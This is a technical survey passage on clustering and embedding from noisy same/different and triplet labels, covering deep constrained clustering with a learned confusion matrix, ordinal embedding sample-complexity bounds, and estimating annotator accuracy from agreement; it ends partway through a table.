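Hard rules can contradict one another. In *PASS*, Chumpitaz-Flores, Duong and colleagues (2026) describe a program that can check for this by merging each group of items connected by must-links, directly or through other items, into one weighted point. If a cannot-link joins two items in the same group, at least one label is wrong. Cannot-links can also conflict with each other. For example, four items that must all be in different clusters do not fit into three clusters. But many wrong labels cause no contradiction.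 If the only label on two photographs is a wrong "same", a hard rule still forces them into the same cluster.

PCKMeans, from 2004, uses soft penalties instead. It adds a fixed penalty for each label the clustering violates, so it can override a label when the items' features are strong evidence against it. However, the penalty is the same whether the label came from a careful or a careless annotator.

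In *Semi-crowdsourced Clustering with Deep Generative Models*, Luo, Tian and colleagues (2018) estimate two probabilities for each annotator, that of answering "same" for a true match and that of answering "different" for a true mismatch. They fit these probabilities jointly with a neural network that models the images, so labels from unreliable annotators count for less. Because the same two probabilities apply to every class, the method also treats someone who confuses only huskies with malamutes as less reliable on pairs of aeroplanes. Luo and colleagues reported better clusters than earlier crowdsourcing methods, but they did not prove that their method recovers the true clusters.

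### How one wrong answer spreads

Hard rules are risky because "same" is transitive: if A matches B and B matches C, then A must match C. Suppose correct "same" answers have already joined three photographs of huskies into one group and three of malamutes into another. If an annotator then wrongly matches one husky with one malamute, transitivity merges all six photographs. That one wrong answer produces nine wrong pairs, or 100 if each group has ten photographs.

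Gui and Shen (2026), in *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?*, analysed programs that ask annotators about one pair at a time, never revisit an answer, and skip any question that earlier answers settle. The damage from a wrong answer depends on when the question comes up. If correct answers have already established that the two groups differ, the program skips the question that the annotator would get wrong. For two groups of three images, a pair that the annotator would wrongly label "same" causes about 2.1 wrong decisions on average over random question orders, counting zero when the program skips it. If the program did not infer labels by transitivity, the pair would cause exactly one. Simulations suggest that the average grows roughly as s^(2/3), where s is the group size, but Gui and Shen have not proved this.

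A wrong "different" label also spreads to other pairs. If A matches B and an annotator wrongly labels B and C "different", the program also separates A from C. Gui and Shen simulated 100 records that all belonged together, with 10 per cent of answers wrong. Asking about pairs in random order left 45.8 per cent of pairs wrongly separated. Comparing one record with all the others first reduced this to 17.4 per cent, because any two records were then linked by at most two answers instead of a long chain.

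The location of the errors matters as well as their number. Gui and Shen had a small language model compare citations of the same papers, and it got 6.6 per cent of the pairs wrong. When the program queried the most similar pairs first, it ended with 0.85 wrong pairs per wrong answer. When they redistributed the same number of errors at random within each group of citations, the figure rose to 3.48.

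Deep constrained clustering avoids these chains by treating each label as evidence about one pair. Nguyen and colleagues used 10,000 labels for 10,000 images in their main experiments, so each image appeared in two pairs on average. With ten equally common classes, about one random pair in ten is a true match. The labels alone therefore connect few images, so the network has to generalize from what the images look like.

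### From membership vectors to a confusion matrix

The network gives each image a membership vector m, a list of K probabilities that add up to 1, one for each class. If the classes of images i and j are drawn independently from these probabilities, the chance that they match is the inner product of the two vectors:

P(same) = m_iᵀm_j.

For example, vectors of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.3) give P(same) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. Training uses the logistic loss, which is −log P(same) for a "same" label and −log(1 − P(same)) for a "different" label. In this example the losses are 0.48 and 0.97. Earlier work had used this loss, and Nguyen and colleagues call a network trained on it alone VanillaDCC.

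To allow for mistakes, they add a confusion matrix A like those in Dawid and Skene's annotator model, with one column for each true class. The annotator in effect sees Am instead of m, so the probability of a "same" label becomes

P("same") = (Am_i)ᵀ(Am_j) = m_iᵀBm_j, where B = AᵀA.

Take the annotator from the first section, who mistakes 20 per cent of huskies for malamutes and 10 per cent of malamutes for huskies. The columns of A are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9), which gives

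| Entry of B | Calculation | Probability of a "same" label |
|---|---|---|
| Two huskies | 0.8² + 0.2² | 0.68 |
| Two malamutes | 0.1² + 0.9² | 0.82 |
| One of each | 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.26 |

The method learns B together with the network. It needs neither A nor a known flip rate, which the corrected losses for two classes require. Learning only B also makes the model more flexible. If annotators have different confusion matrices and receive pairs at random, the probability of "same" still has the form m_iᵀBm_j, with B now an average over annotators. Because the method learns only this average, it cannot identify which annotators are unreliable.

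Ibrahim and colleagues call this kind of training end-to-end because the network learns directly from the items and the noisy labels. The alternative is to first combine the labels into one best guess per item, then train on those guesses.

### Why B makes the answer ambiguous

Once B is free to vary, different explanations can fit the labels equally well. The numbers in the table could come from a confused annotator labeling clear photographs, or from a perfect annotator labeling ambiguous ones, where every husky has the membership vector (0.8, 0.2) and every malamute has (0.1, 0.9). Both explanations predict "same" with probabilities of 0.68, 0.82 and 0.26, so no number of labels can distinguish them.

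Let M be the matrix whose columns are the membership vectors. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing M with Q⁻¹M and B with QᵀBQ leaves every predicted probability unchanged. Memberships must be nonnegative and each column must sum to 1, which rules out many choices of Q but not all of them.

Nguyen and colleagues choose among the remaining explanations by maximizing log det(MMᵀ). The determinant measures the volume that the membership vectors span, so it is zero if all images have the same vector and grows as the vectors spread out. With one husky and one malamute, the determinant is 1 if the photographs are clear and (0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.1)², or 0.49, if they are ambiguous. The method therefore chooses the explanation in which the photographs are clear and the annotator made the errors.

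This choice is right only if the images are spread out enough. For three classes, the necessary spread can be shown on a triangle with one corner for each class. An image that certainly belongs to one class is at that class's corner, and an image that is equally likely to belong to any of the three is in the middle. Two conditions appear in the theorems.

- The anchor sample condition requires at least one image at every corner.
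- The sufficiently scattered condition is weaker. Stretch a rubber band around all the points. The area inside it must contain the largest circle that fits in the triangle, and a technical clause excludes cases in which a rotated triangle would fit the points equally well.

The weaker condition does not require any image to sit at a corner. But the circle touches all three sides, so some images must lie on each side and therefore have zero probability of belonging to one of the classes. With only two classes, the triangle shrinks to a line and the two conditions are the same.

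If the points are sufficiently scattered, any transformation that spread them further would push some of them out of the triangle. In the proof, this means that |det(Q)| is at least 1, with equality only when Q just renames the classes, which is harmless. The alternative memberships Q⁻¹M have a volume of det(MMᵀ)/det(Q)², so the true memberships have the largest volume.

In practice, training minimizes the average logistic loss minus λ·log det(MMᵀ), where λ sets the weight of the volume term. This term favors clusters of equal size. If every image sits at a corner, the determinant is the product of the class sizes. For 100 photographs in two classes, it is 2,500 with a 50–50 split and 900 with a 90–10 split. Training can therefore accept a slightly worse fit to the labels in exchange for more equal clusters, whereas the theorem compares volumes only among solutions that fit the labels as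 well as possible. All three image collections in the experiments have classes of equal size, so they do not test whether this preference for equal clusters causes problems.

### What the theorems cover

Nguyen and colleagues prove three main results about recovering the memberships of N images from L labels.

| Annotator model | Condition on the images | Number of labels | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
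| No confusion matrix | Anchor samples | Finite | A bound on the average error of the memberships |
| No confusion matrix | Sufficiently scattered | Infinite limit | Exact memberships, up to class names |
| Unknown confusion matrix | Sufficiently scattered | Infinite limit | Exact memberships, up to class names, if the volume is as large as possible |

The third result, the guarantee for noisy labels, also requires A to be invertible. If annotators see no difference between huskies and malamutes, the two columns of A are identical and no amount of data will separate the breeds. Further results extend the conclusions to new images, with an error that shrinks as N grows.

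The noise theorem is an identifiability result, so it does not show how well the method works with 10,000 labels. Nguyen and colleagues list this as a limitation. They also note that the model gives every image in a class the same chance of confusion, although a blurred photograph is harder to label than a clear one.

The finite-sample bound, which applies to the model without a confusion matrix, is loose. Its main term is proportional to N/K and shrinks roughly as 1/√L. Nguyen and colleagues note that the bound is informative only when N is below the order of K√L. With 10 classes and 10,000 labels, that limit is about 1,000 images, ignoring constants, but the experiments used 10,000 images. Covering that many would take about a million labels, or 2 per cent of all possible pairs, compared with 0.02 per cent in the experiments. Nguyen and colleagues describe the bound as a worst case and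 observe that the loss works with far fewer labels in practice.

The theorem as stated also gives no information, however many labels are collected. Its proof assumes that every network under consideration gives every pair of images a match probability above some α greater than zero, and that one of these networks comes within a distance ν of every true membership vector. Two anchor images from different classes have a true match probability of zero, and that network gives them at most 2ν, so α must be smaller than 2ν. The bound on the average squared error of the match probabilities contains the term 16ν/α, which is therefore larger than 8, but that error can never exceed 1. A more careful treatment of probabilities near zero might repair the theorem.

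The noise theorem has a related gap because two of its assumptions cannot both hold exactly. It assumes that the network can represent the true memberships exactly, and the sufficiently scattered condition requires some of those memberships to be zero. But the network ends in a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities that are always above zero. Both assumptions can hold approximately, since a softmax output can be arbitrarily close to zero, but the theorem does not quantify the error this approximation causes.

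Nguyen and colleagues tested the theory most directly on artificial data with three classes, using labels generated from a known confusion matrix. Under that matrix, two items of the third class were labeled "same" with probability 0.34, only slightly more than the 0.30 for an item of the third class paired with one of the first. Adding the volume term made the recovered memberships much more accurate. This supports the argument about ambiguity in a case where the noise model is true by construction.

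### Experiments with machine errors

The image experiments used STL-10, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, three collections of photographs with ten classes each. Nguyen and colleagues first converted each image to 512 features with a network trained without labels using another team's method. VolMaxDCC and its deep competitors then learned from these features. The features already separated the classes fairly well, since plain k-means on them reached accuracies of 71, 78 and 85 per cent.

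Nguyen and colleagues created wrong labels by training deliberately weak classifiers and labelling a pair "same" when the classifier put both images in the same class. The table gives percentage accuracy on the 10,000 training images, averaged over five runs, after each cluster was matched to a class. C-IDEC combines the logistic loss with a term for reconstructing the features. DC-GMM, a probabilistic model, was given the true error rate.

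| Dataset | Wrong labels | PCKMeans | DC-GMM | C-IDEC | VanillaDCC | VolMaxDCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 0% | 70 | 88 | 89 | 93 | 91 |
| STL-10 | 8.3% | 70 | 75 | 77 | 78 | 80 |
| STL-10 | 10.3% | 69 | 70 | 70 | 72 | 79 |
| STL-10 | 15.0% | 64 | 60 | 57 | 56 | 79 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 67 | 91 | 90 | 92 | 91 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.9% | 70 | 86 | 86 | 86 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.7% | 72 | 76 | 76 | 76 | 83 |
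| CIFAR-10 | 10.9% | 70 | 74 | 73 | 68 | 82 |
| ImageNet-10 | 0% | 70 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| ImageNet-10 | 3.4% | 66 | 93 | 93 | 92 | 94 |
| ImageNet-10 | 6.9% | 72 | 84 | 88 | 84 | 92 |
| ImageNet-10 | 11.2% | 62 | 71 | 80 | 65 | 91 |

VolMaxDCC had little advantage when labels were correct or nearly so, but its advantage grew quickly with the error rate. On unseen images, its accuracy was within about two points of these figures. At the highest error rate on each dataset, every other method that used the labels did worse than k-means, which used none.

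The overall error rate of 11 per cent does not show how unreliable the "same" labels were, which helps explain the damage. With ten equally common classes, 10 per cent of random pairs are true matches, so an annotator who always answered "different" would be wrong only 10 per cent of the time. If the total error rate is above 10 per cent, more "same" labels are wrong than right. On ImageNet-10, if the classifier chose each class equally often, 5.6 per cent of all pairs were wrongly labelled "same" and 4.4 per cent were correctly labelled "same".

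A "same" label was weak but useful evidence, raising the chance of a true match from 10 to about 44 per cent. VanillaDCC cannot represent this and pushes the predicted probability of a match towards 1. VolMaxDCC can learn through B how weak the evidence is, which probably explains much of its advantage.

These classifier errors do not fit the noise model perfectly. A weak classifier makes more mistakes on unusual images, and it makes the same mistake every time an image appears. Its labels never contradict one another because they all come from a single division of the images into classes, so checking for contradictions would not reveal the errors. The good results therefore suggest that VolMaxDCC tolerates some departures from its assumptions.

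VolMaxDCC's advantage also depends on the measure. Normalized mutual information measures how much information the clusters give about the classes, without matching clusters to classes one by one. On STL-10, k-means scored 0.75, while VolMaxDCC scored between 0.64 and 0.68 with noisy labels and 0.82 with correct ones. The choice of network matters too. On STL-10 with 15 per cent of labels wrong, a deeper network raised VolMaxDCC's accuracy from 79 to 85 per cent, but on CIFAR-10 it slightly lowered accuracy.

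### Experiments with paid annotators

Nguyen and colleagues sent 8,994 pairs of images from ImageNet-10 to Mechanical Turk, checked the answers by hand, and found that 23.09 per cent were wrong.

| Method | Accuracy on training images (%) | Accuracy on unseen images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| COP-KMeans | 68 | – |
| k-means, no labels | 84 | – |
| PCKMeans | 84 | – |
| DC-GMM | 87 | 85 |
| C-IDEC | 91 | 90 |
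| VolMaxDCC | 95 | 94 |

VolMaxDCC made just over half as many errors as the next best method. Treating the labels as hard rules left COP-KMeans 16 points below k-means. The table has no result for VanillaDCC, so it does not show how much of VolMaxDCC's improvement over C-IDEC came from the confusion matrix and the volume term. The results also come from a single set of labels on one collection of images.

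C-IDEC reached 91 per cent with these human labels but only 80 per cent with the machine labels on the same collection, although the human labels had twice the error rate. DC-GMM and VolMaxDCC also did better with the human labels, so the error rate alone does not predict how much label errors harm clustering.

This may be because a larger share of the pairs in the human test were true matches, which would have made the "same" labels more reliable. Or the human mistakes may have been more random. A weak classifier's mistakes depend on what the images look like, so a network can learn them as if they were real patterns, whereas careless clicks tend to cancel out. Nguyen and colleagues report only the overall error rate for the human labels, which is not enough to decide between these explanations.

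### Later work and labels from language models

Some later theory gives guarantees for a finite number of labels by changing the problem. *Almost Asymptotically Optimal Active Clustering Through Pairwise Observations* (2026) lets the algorithm choose each question. Annotators answer "same" with a probability p above one half for true matches and q below one half for mismatches. The algorithm stops once its clustering is correct with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent, and on average uses close to the fewest possible questions. It doesn't need to know the number of clusters. But to reach any desired confidence on a fixed set of items, it needs fresh, independent answers when it repeats a question. It also assumes that p and q are the same for all pairs, whereas a confusion matrix allows some classes to be harder to tell apart than others.

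Much recent practical work uses language models instead of paid annotators and short texts instead of images. *Cequel* (2025) limits the number of questions to a fixed total and weights each must-link and cannot-link separately to reduce the harm from wrong ones. *Optimized Algorithms for Text Clustering with LLM-Generated Constraints* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has the model group several texts at once, which reduced the number of questions more than twentyfold at similar accuracy. It uses repeated questions to find a distance within which the model's answers are consistent. It then treats "same" labels on texts closer than that as hard constraints and the others as soft penalties. Consistency is an imperfect test, though, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

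Nie, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Group-Penalty k-means for Text Clustering with Noisy LLM-Generated Constraints*, checked LLM-generated labels against the true classes of nine text collections. As with the image pairs, "same" labels (must-links) were less accurate than "different" labels (cannot-links). Cannot-links were right 97.75 per cent of the time. Must-links were right 72.57 per cent of the time with an earlier method from Jia and colleagues, and 88.91 per cent with a new method that compares each text only with a clear example nearby.

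Nie and colleagues then gave the same constraints to different clustering algorithms. Their own method, GPKMeans, uses soft penalties and averaged 58.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 53.1 per cent for k-means without constraints. COP-KMeans trailed GPKMeans by an average of 7.2 points on the eight collections where it produced results. The methods of Jia and colleagues broke fewer constraints than GPKMeans but were less accurate.

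GPKMeans limits the harm from transitivity by capping the penalty for each group of linked texts at λ, whatever the group's size. With a separate penalty of λ on each pair, a wrong group of 20 texts, which contains 190 pairs, could shift the objective that the algorithm minimizes by up to 190λ. Nie and colleagues prove that wrong groups shift the objective by at most the sum of their capped penalties. However, a clustering with a nearly optimal objective may still put many texts in the wrong class. The theorem for VolMaxDCC concerns the true classes, but it holds only as the number of labels approaches infinity.

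## Building an embedding from noisy judgements of which item is closer

Same-or-different labels can divide items into groups, but they do not show how similar the groups are. Triplet labels can show this because each one puts two distances in order, and many together can produce a map. Ordinal embedding places n items in a d-dimensional space so that the distances between them agree with the triplet labels. It uses only the labels, without photographs or other features of the items. The idea goes back to work by Roger Shepard and Joseph Kruskal on psychological data in the 1960s.

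Earlier theory showed that the estimated embedding converges to the correct one as the number of items grows without limit. Jain, Jamieson and Nowak (2016), in *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding*, gave error bounds for a finite number of items and labels, even when some of the labels are wrong.

### What triplet labels leave open

Moving, rotating or reflecting a map changes none of its distances, so triplet labels cannot determine its position or orientation. Doubling every distance changes no comparison, so correct labels cannot determine the scale either. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (2026), these are the only ambiguities that remain for points in ordinary space as the number of items grows without limit.

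Triplet answers constrain the map less when there are few items. For example, A could be at 0 and B at 0.5 on a line, with C at either 1.5 or 2. Every triplet question has the same answer in both maps, although one is not a rescaled copy of the other.

Mistakes can help to tell such maps apart if they are more common on close calls. Let D_ij be the squared distance between items i and j, and suppose that people judge i to be closer to j than to k with probability

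P(j closer than k) = σ(D_ik − D_ij).

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a difference in squared distances as the margin. The function that turns this difference into a probability, here σ, is called the link. The table shows how often people would give the correct answer.

| Correct answer | C at 1.5 | C at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A is closer to B than to C | 88% | 98% |
| B is closer to A than to C | 68% | 88% |
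| C is closer to B than to A | 78% | 85% |

With enough answers, these percentages distinguish the two maps. They also determine the scale, because doubling all distances would make mistakes rarer. Annotators who never made mistakes would therefore reveal less about the distances.

### Predicting new judgements

Predicting the answers to new triplet questions is easier than finding the right embedding, and the theorem about prediction assumes less. It allows the probability of a correct answer to differ between triplets, as long as each probability is above one half. It still requires the questions to be a uniformly random sample of all possible triplets and the answers to be independent.

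Fitting the positions directly is a non-convex problem, so an algorithm may stop at a poor solution. Jain, Jamieson and Nowak avoid this by fitting the Gram matrix G, whose entry G_ij is the inner product of the positions of items i and j. The margin is then

D_ik − D_ij = G_kk − G_jj − 2G_ik + 2G_ij.

This is linear in G, which makes the logistic loss convex. Their estimator minimizes the average loss under two limits. No entry of G may exceed γ in absolute value, which keeps every item within √γ of the centre. The nuclear norm of G, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, may not exceed λ. The second limit replaces the requirement that the map have only d dimensions, because that requirement would make the problem non-convex again.

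For m labels, the theorem bounds how far the expected loss of the fitted map exceeds that of the true one. If the true map has d dimensions, then with probability at least 1 − δ and for all but very small m,

excess loss ≤ 8γ√(18·d·n·log n / m) + γ√(288·log(2/δ) / m).

The number of labels must therefore grow in proportion to dn log n, but the constants are large. One example has 100 items in two dimensions, with γ = 1 and δ = 0.05. At this value of γ, people answer even the clearest possible question correctly only 98 per cent of the time.

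| Quantity | Number |
|---|---|
| dn log n | 921 |
| Different triplet questions | 485,100 |
| Labels needed for a bound below 0.69 | 2.4 million |
| Labels needed for a bound of 0.1 | 113 million |

A useless map that puts every item at the same point has a loss of 0.69, so the bound is uninformative below 2.4 million labels. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take about 230 independent answers to every possible question. The theorem is useful for understanding how fast the error falls, but not for planning a study of this size.

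Researchers sometimes still use the rate to decide how many triplets to collect. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) cites it to justify using a number of triplets proportional to nd log n to compare language models' similarity judgements, but fits the embeddings with a loss that the theorem does not cover.

### From good predictions to the right map

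Jain, Jamieson and Nowak assume that the link is known so that they can recover distances. Under the logistic link, an answer that people give 73 per cent of the time implies a margin of 1. But margins are differences between squared distances, so adding the same number to every squared distance leaves them unchanged. Even perfect knowledge of the margins therefore leaves that number undetermined.

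The limit on dimensions determines the missing average squared distance, much as maximizing volume settled the ambiguity in VolMaxDCC. If the average is subtracted from each squared distance between different items, and n is greater than d + 2, the second-largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix equals that average. For items at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, both are 3.33. Adding the eigenvalue back gives the true squared distances. The estimated map therefore converges to the true one, up to rotation and reflection, as the number of labels grows.

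The result is much weaker for finite data. Answers to clear-cut questions are nearly always right, so it is hard to estimate the size of the margin from them. In the example with γ = 1, the theorem converts an excess loss of 0.1 into a bound of about 130,000 on the mean squared error of the margins, although that error can never exceed 64. Even with the best constant for this argument, the bound would be 160.

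An incorrect link function can distort the map however many labels there are. Suppose the two squared distances are 1 and 2 in one question and 11 and 12 in another. The logistic link gives a 73 per cent chance of a correct answer to both questions. The crowd kernel, another common link, depends mainly on the ratio of the squared distances and gives about 67 per cent for the first question and 52 per cent for the second. Fitting the logistic link to answers that follow the crowd kernel would therefore give an estimated difference between the squared distances in the second question of 0.09 instead of 1. Preference training has the same problem when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong.

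A constant flip rate is worse for recovery, because the frequency of mistakes then contains no information about distance. As with preference labels, the logistic link would imply the same margin for every question, however close the comparison. The prediction theorem still holds, but it only compares the fitted map's loss with the true map's loss, and a distorted map with more equal margins may have a lower loss than the true one.

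Jain, Mason and Nowak (2017), in *Learning Low-Dimensional Metrics*, added a rate for recovery, showing that the mean squared error of the Gram matrix shrinks in proportion to √(γn log n / m). Their proof assumes that the fitted matrix has only d dimensions, which the nuclear-norm limit does not ensure. They also noticed that the factor d in the earlier bound was unnecessary, because if every item is within √γ of the centre, the nuclear norm cannot exceed γn, whatever the dimension. In the example above, removing this factor lowers the number of labels needed for a bound of 0.1 from 113 million to about 58 million. Dimension can still matter indirectly, because γ grows with d if the items are equally spread out in every direction.

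The 2017 paper also covers items with p known features, where the task is to learn which combinations of features determine similarity. The number of labels needed then grows roughly with dp instead of dn, and the learned combinations can be applied to new items. For this problem, Jain, Mason and Nowak proved that no estimator can improve on their worst-case rate by more than constant and logarithmic factors. In simulations with 200 items, the number of labels needed for a fixed relative error grew roughly linearly with both d and p.

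### Fitting the positions directly

Most practitioners fit the positions directly, despite the non-convexity, and simulations in the 2016 paper show that this works well. Jain, Jamieson and Nowak placed 64 random points in two or eight dimensions and compared three algorithms on 10,000 new triplets. The nuclear-norm method, which is closest to the theorem, was the least accurate because it shrinks the map towards its centre. Two alternatives, correcting the shrinkage and keeping only the d largest eigenvalues at each step, were more accurate and gave nearly identical results. Ordinary gradient descent on the positions produced almost the same maps. The theorem does not cover any of these better methods.

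Vankadara, Lohaus and colleagues (2019), in *Insights into Ordinal Embedding Algorithms*, ran about 500 experiments with ten algorithms. Soft ordinal embedding was the most accurate overall. For a label that puts i closer to j than to k, its loss is

max(0, 1 + distance(i, j) − distance(i, k)),

so the loss is zero once k is at least one unit farther away than j. On correct labels, this method consistently satisfied nearly all of the training triplets, which suggests that poor local solutions are rarely a problem. Accuracy improved sharply between about 0.5 and 1 times nd log n labels. For 100 items in two dimensions, that is only 460 to 920 labels, compared with the 2.4 million at which the bound becomes informative.

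In a separate test, Vankadara and colleagues flipped triplets at random on USPS, a set of handwritten digits. Every method got worse as the flip rate rose. Soft ordinal embedding matched or beat the others at low flip rates. At moderate and high rates, it performed about as well as three other methods that fit positions directly, and all four beat a small neural network and the methods that fit a Gram matrix. The triplets came from computed distances between images, so the test does not measure how well the methods handle human mistakes.

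Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and Luo (2026), in *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch*, assume two widely believed conjectures, P ≠ NP and the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard certain problems are to approximate. Under these assumptions, they prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to satisfy noticeably more than half of the triplets, even when some embedding satisfies nearly all of them. Placing the items at random on a line already satisfies half on average.

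This is consistent with the good experimental results, because the hard cases are specially constructed and random flips are much milder. It is also consistent with the convex estimator's guarantee. A map can satisfy almost every triplet by tiny margins and still have a logistic loss close to 0.69. Matching that loss is easy and gives little information about how many triplets the fitted map satisfies.

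### Measuring uncertainty or doing without a map

The bounds are too loose to show how far to trust a particular map, so *Uncertainty Estimates for Ordinal Embeddings* (Lohaus, Hennig and von Luxburg, 2019) estimates uncertainty from the data. Its bootstrap method repeatedly draws part of the labels at random, fits a map to each part, and rotates and rescales the maps to match. If an item's position varies widely between maps, the labels do not determine it well. The same variation gives a probability for each possible triplet answer.

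In one experiment, Lohaus and colleagues simulated observers who perceived a physical stimulus, such as contrast, differently. The estimated uncertainty about each point's position reflected how much the observers' perceptions differed. Simulations also suggested that the probabilities for triplet answers were well calibrated. But Lohaus and colleagues point out that the method cannot detect a bias in the model itself. It also cannot reveal a misconception that all annotators share.

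Some tasks can be learned directly from comparisons, without an embedding. *Lens depth function and k-relative neighborhood graph* (2016) argues for this approach because embedding algorithms were slow and sensitive to noise and to the chosen dimension. TripletBoost, which Perrot and von Luxburg (2018) introduced in *Boosting for Comparison-Based Learning*, uses it to sort items into known classes. Each rule in TripletBoost takes two reference items from different classes and uses triplets that show which of the two another item is closer to. A single rule is weak and gives no answer where a triplet is missing, so boosting combines many rules, giving more weight to items that earlier rules misclassified.

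Perrot and von Luxburg assume that every triplet has the same chance of being wrong. Their bound on the classification error shrinks as the number of classified examples grows. The flip rate and the number of triplets affect the bound only indirectly, through how confidently their method, TripletBoost, classifies its training examples. In experiments, they found TripletBoost competitive with existing methods and quite resistant to noise. They also considered embedding too slow for more than about a thousand items, but a year later Vankadara and colleagues weakened that argument by using graphics processors to embed a dataset of 581,000 items.

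### Neural embeddings and labels with high loss

Deep metric learning trains a neural network to turn an item, such as a photograph, into a point. Unlike a map of fixed items, the network can place photographs that were not in its training data. A common way to handle wrong labels is to discard or down-weight pairs and triplets with a high loss, on the theory that wrong labels are harder to fit.

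Suppose 100 of 1,000 triplet labels are wrong, and a partly trained network orders 80 per cent of the triplets correctly, regardless of which labels are wrong. It will contradict 80 of the wrong labels and 180 of the correct ones. Discarding all 260 reduces the share of wrong labels from 10 to 2.7 per cent, but it also removes every correct label that could have corrected the network's mistakes. A network that is already 95 per cent accurate contradicts 95 wrong labels and only 45 correct ones, so the heuristic works best when the network starts from good features. It also conflicts with the common practice of concentrating training on difficult examples, because these have a high loss too.

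*Enhancing Sample Utilization in Noise-Robust Deep Metric Learning With Subgroup-Based Positive-Pair Selection* (2025) follows this approach by selecting which pairs to treat as similar. Tests by Vankadara and colleagues offer some evidence on down-weighting in ordinal embedding without a deep network. One algorithm they tested, t-STE, has a loss that grows only slowly when a label strongly contradicts the map. At moderate and high flip rates, it did about as well as similar methods without this feature.

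Another option is to model the errors. *Stochastic Order Learning* (2026) trains a network on items with noisy ranks, using the order within each pair. Its loss allows for errors in the recorded ranks, but the developer has to supply the assumed spread of those errors.

None of the theorems discussed here fully covers a neural embedding trained on noisy triplets. *Optimal Sample Complexity of Contrastive Learning* (Alon, Avdiukhin and colleagues, 2023) comes close by ignoring the network's architecture and counting only its d output dimensions. Its theorem allows wrong labels and shows that, for n fixed items, on the order of min(nd, n²)/g² triplets are enough to come within g of the lowest possible error, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 10,000 images, 512 dimensions and a g of 5 percentage points, this is about 2 billion triplets. In tests with a standard image network, the theory predicted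 well how the error changed with the number of samples.

The theorem assumes that training finds the best possible map for the labels, which gradient descent may not find. It also applies only to new questions about the same n images, so it does not show that the network will place unfamiliar images correctly. Its error rate counts disagreements with the noisy labels. If all labels have the same flip rate ε, this noisy error can be converted to a clean error in the same way as for losses with a constant sum, so at ε = 0.1 a noisy error of 18 per cent corresponds to a clean error of 10 per cent. The conversion fails if the flip rate varies between triplets.

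More recent theorems close some gaps but leave others. Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimal VC Dimension of Contrastive Learning with Margin* that the number of triplets needed does not depend on the dimension when one item in each triplet is always at least 1 + α times as far away as the other. The number then grows only as n/α², for α below 1, but the assumption excludes the close calls on which people often disagree. *Metric Learning in an RKHS* (2025) allows a different error probability for each triplet and covers some non-linear measures of distance. But it learns distances on top of a fixed transformation of the features, whereas a neural network also learns the transformation.

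Contrastive learning trains networks to bring similar items together and push dissimilar ones apart. *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss* (2026) explains that other bounds for contrastive learning require little more than independent training examples. Wrong labels do not violate that requirement, but the bounds then limit the loss on new examples whose labels have the same kinds of errors.

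If an adversary chooses the errors, more data may not help. *Contrastive Learning with Nasty Noise* (Zhao, 2025) considers an adversary who can alter a fixed share of the training triplets, say 10 per cent. Suppose two embeddings disagree about which item is closer in 20 per cent of triplets. By flipping half of the labels on those triplets, the adversary can make the data look the same whichever embedding is true. No method can then guarantee an error below 20 per cent, however many triplets it receives.

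## Estimating each annotator's accuracy along with the scores

Labels from a careful annotator should count for more than labels from someone who clicks at random. Platforms often try to find careful annotators by including test questions with known answers, but these cost money and aren't available for every task. The alternative is to estimate each person's accuracy from the labels themselves. VolMaxDCC learned only an average over all annotators, while the methods below estimate a separate number for each one.

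Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked on this problem for patient records whose true responses were unknown. Their method, expectation-maximization (EM), uses the current error rates to calculate the probability of each possible true answer, then uses those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates, and repeats. Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure", but its estimates can be overconfident. According to *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, it often estimates error probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, including in the 1979 paper.

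### How agreement reveals accuracy

Suppose annotators A, B and C answer the same yes-or-no questions and make mistakes independently. Define an annotator's reliability as 1 − 2ε, where ε is their error rate. Reliability is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who guesses and −1 for someone who is always wrong. The share of questions on which two annotators agree, minus the share on which they disagree, equals the product of their reliabilities. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) uses this fact to estimate each annotator's reliability.

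If the three annotators are right 90, 80 and 60 per cent of the time, their reliabilities are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, but a researcher sees only how often they agree with one another.

| Pair | Agreement | Agreement minus disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 74% | 0.48 |
| A and C | 58% | 0.16 |
| B and C | 56% | 0.12 |

Multiplying the two values that involve A and dividing by the third gives 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64. This is the square of A's reliability, so A's reliability is 0.8 and A is right 90 per cent of the time. The same calculation works for B and C. Labels from A and B alone would not be enough to find their accuracies, because A and B would also agree 74 per cent of the time if each were right about 85 per cent of the time.

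The best way to combine the answers is to weight each annotator's vote by log((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is that annotator's error rate. The weights for A, B and C are 2.2, 1.4 and 0.4, so A outvotes the other two together. The weighted vote is right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87.6 per cent for a simple majority.

Learning these weights can take a lot of data. Bonald and Combes prove that halving everyone's reliability raises the number of questions needed roughly sixteenfold. If each annotator answers only a tenth of the questions, the number rises a hundredfold, because two annotators rarely answer the same question.

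### When annotators share mistakes

The calculation fails if annotators tend to make the same mistakes. In the example, B and C are both wrong on 8 per cent of questions. If a shared misconception raised this to 11 per cent without changing their individual accuracies, they would agree 62 per cent of the time instead of 56.

| Annotator | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 78% |
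| B | 80% | 92% |
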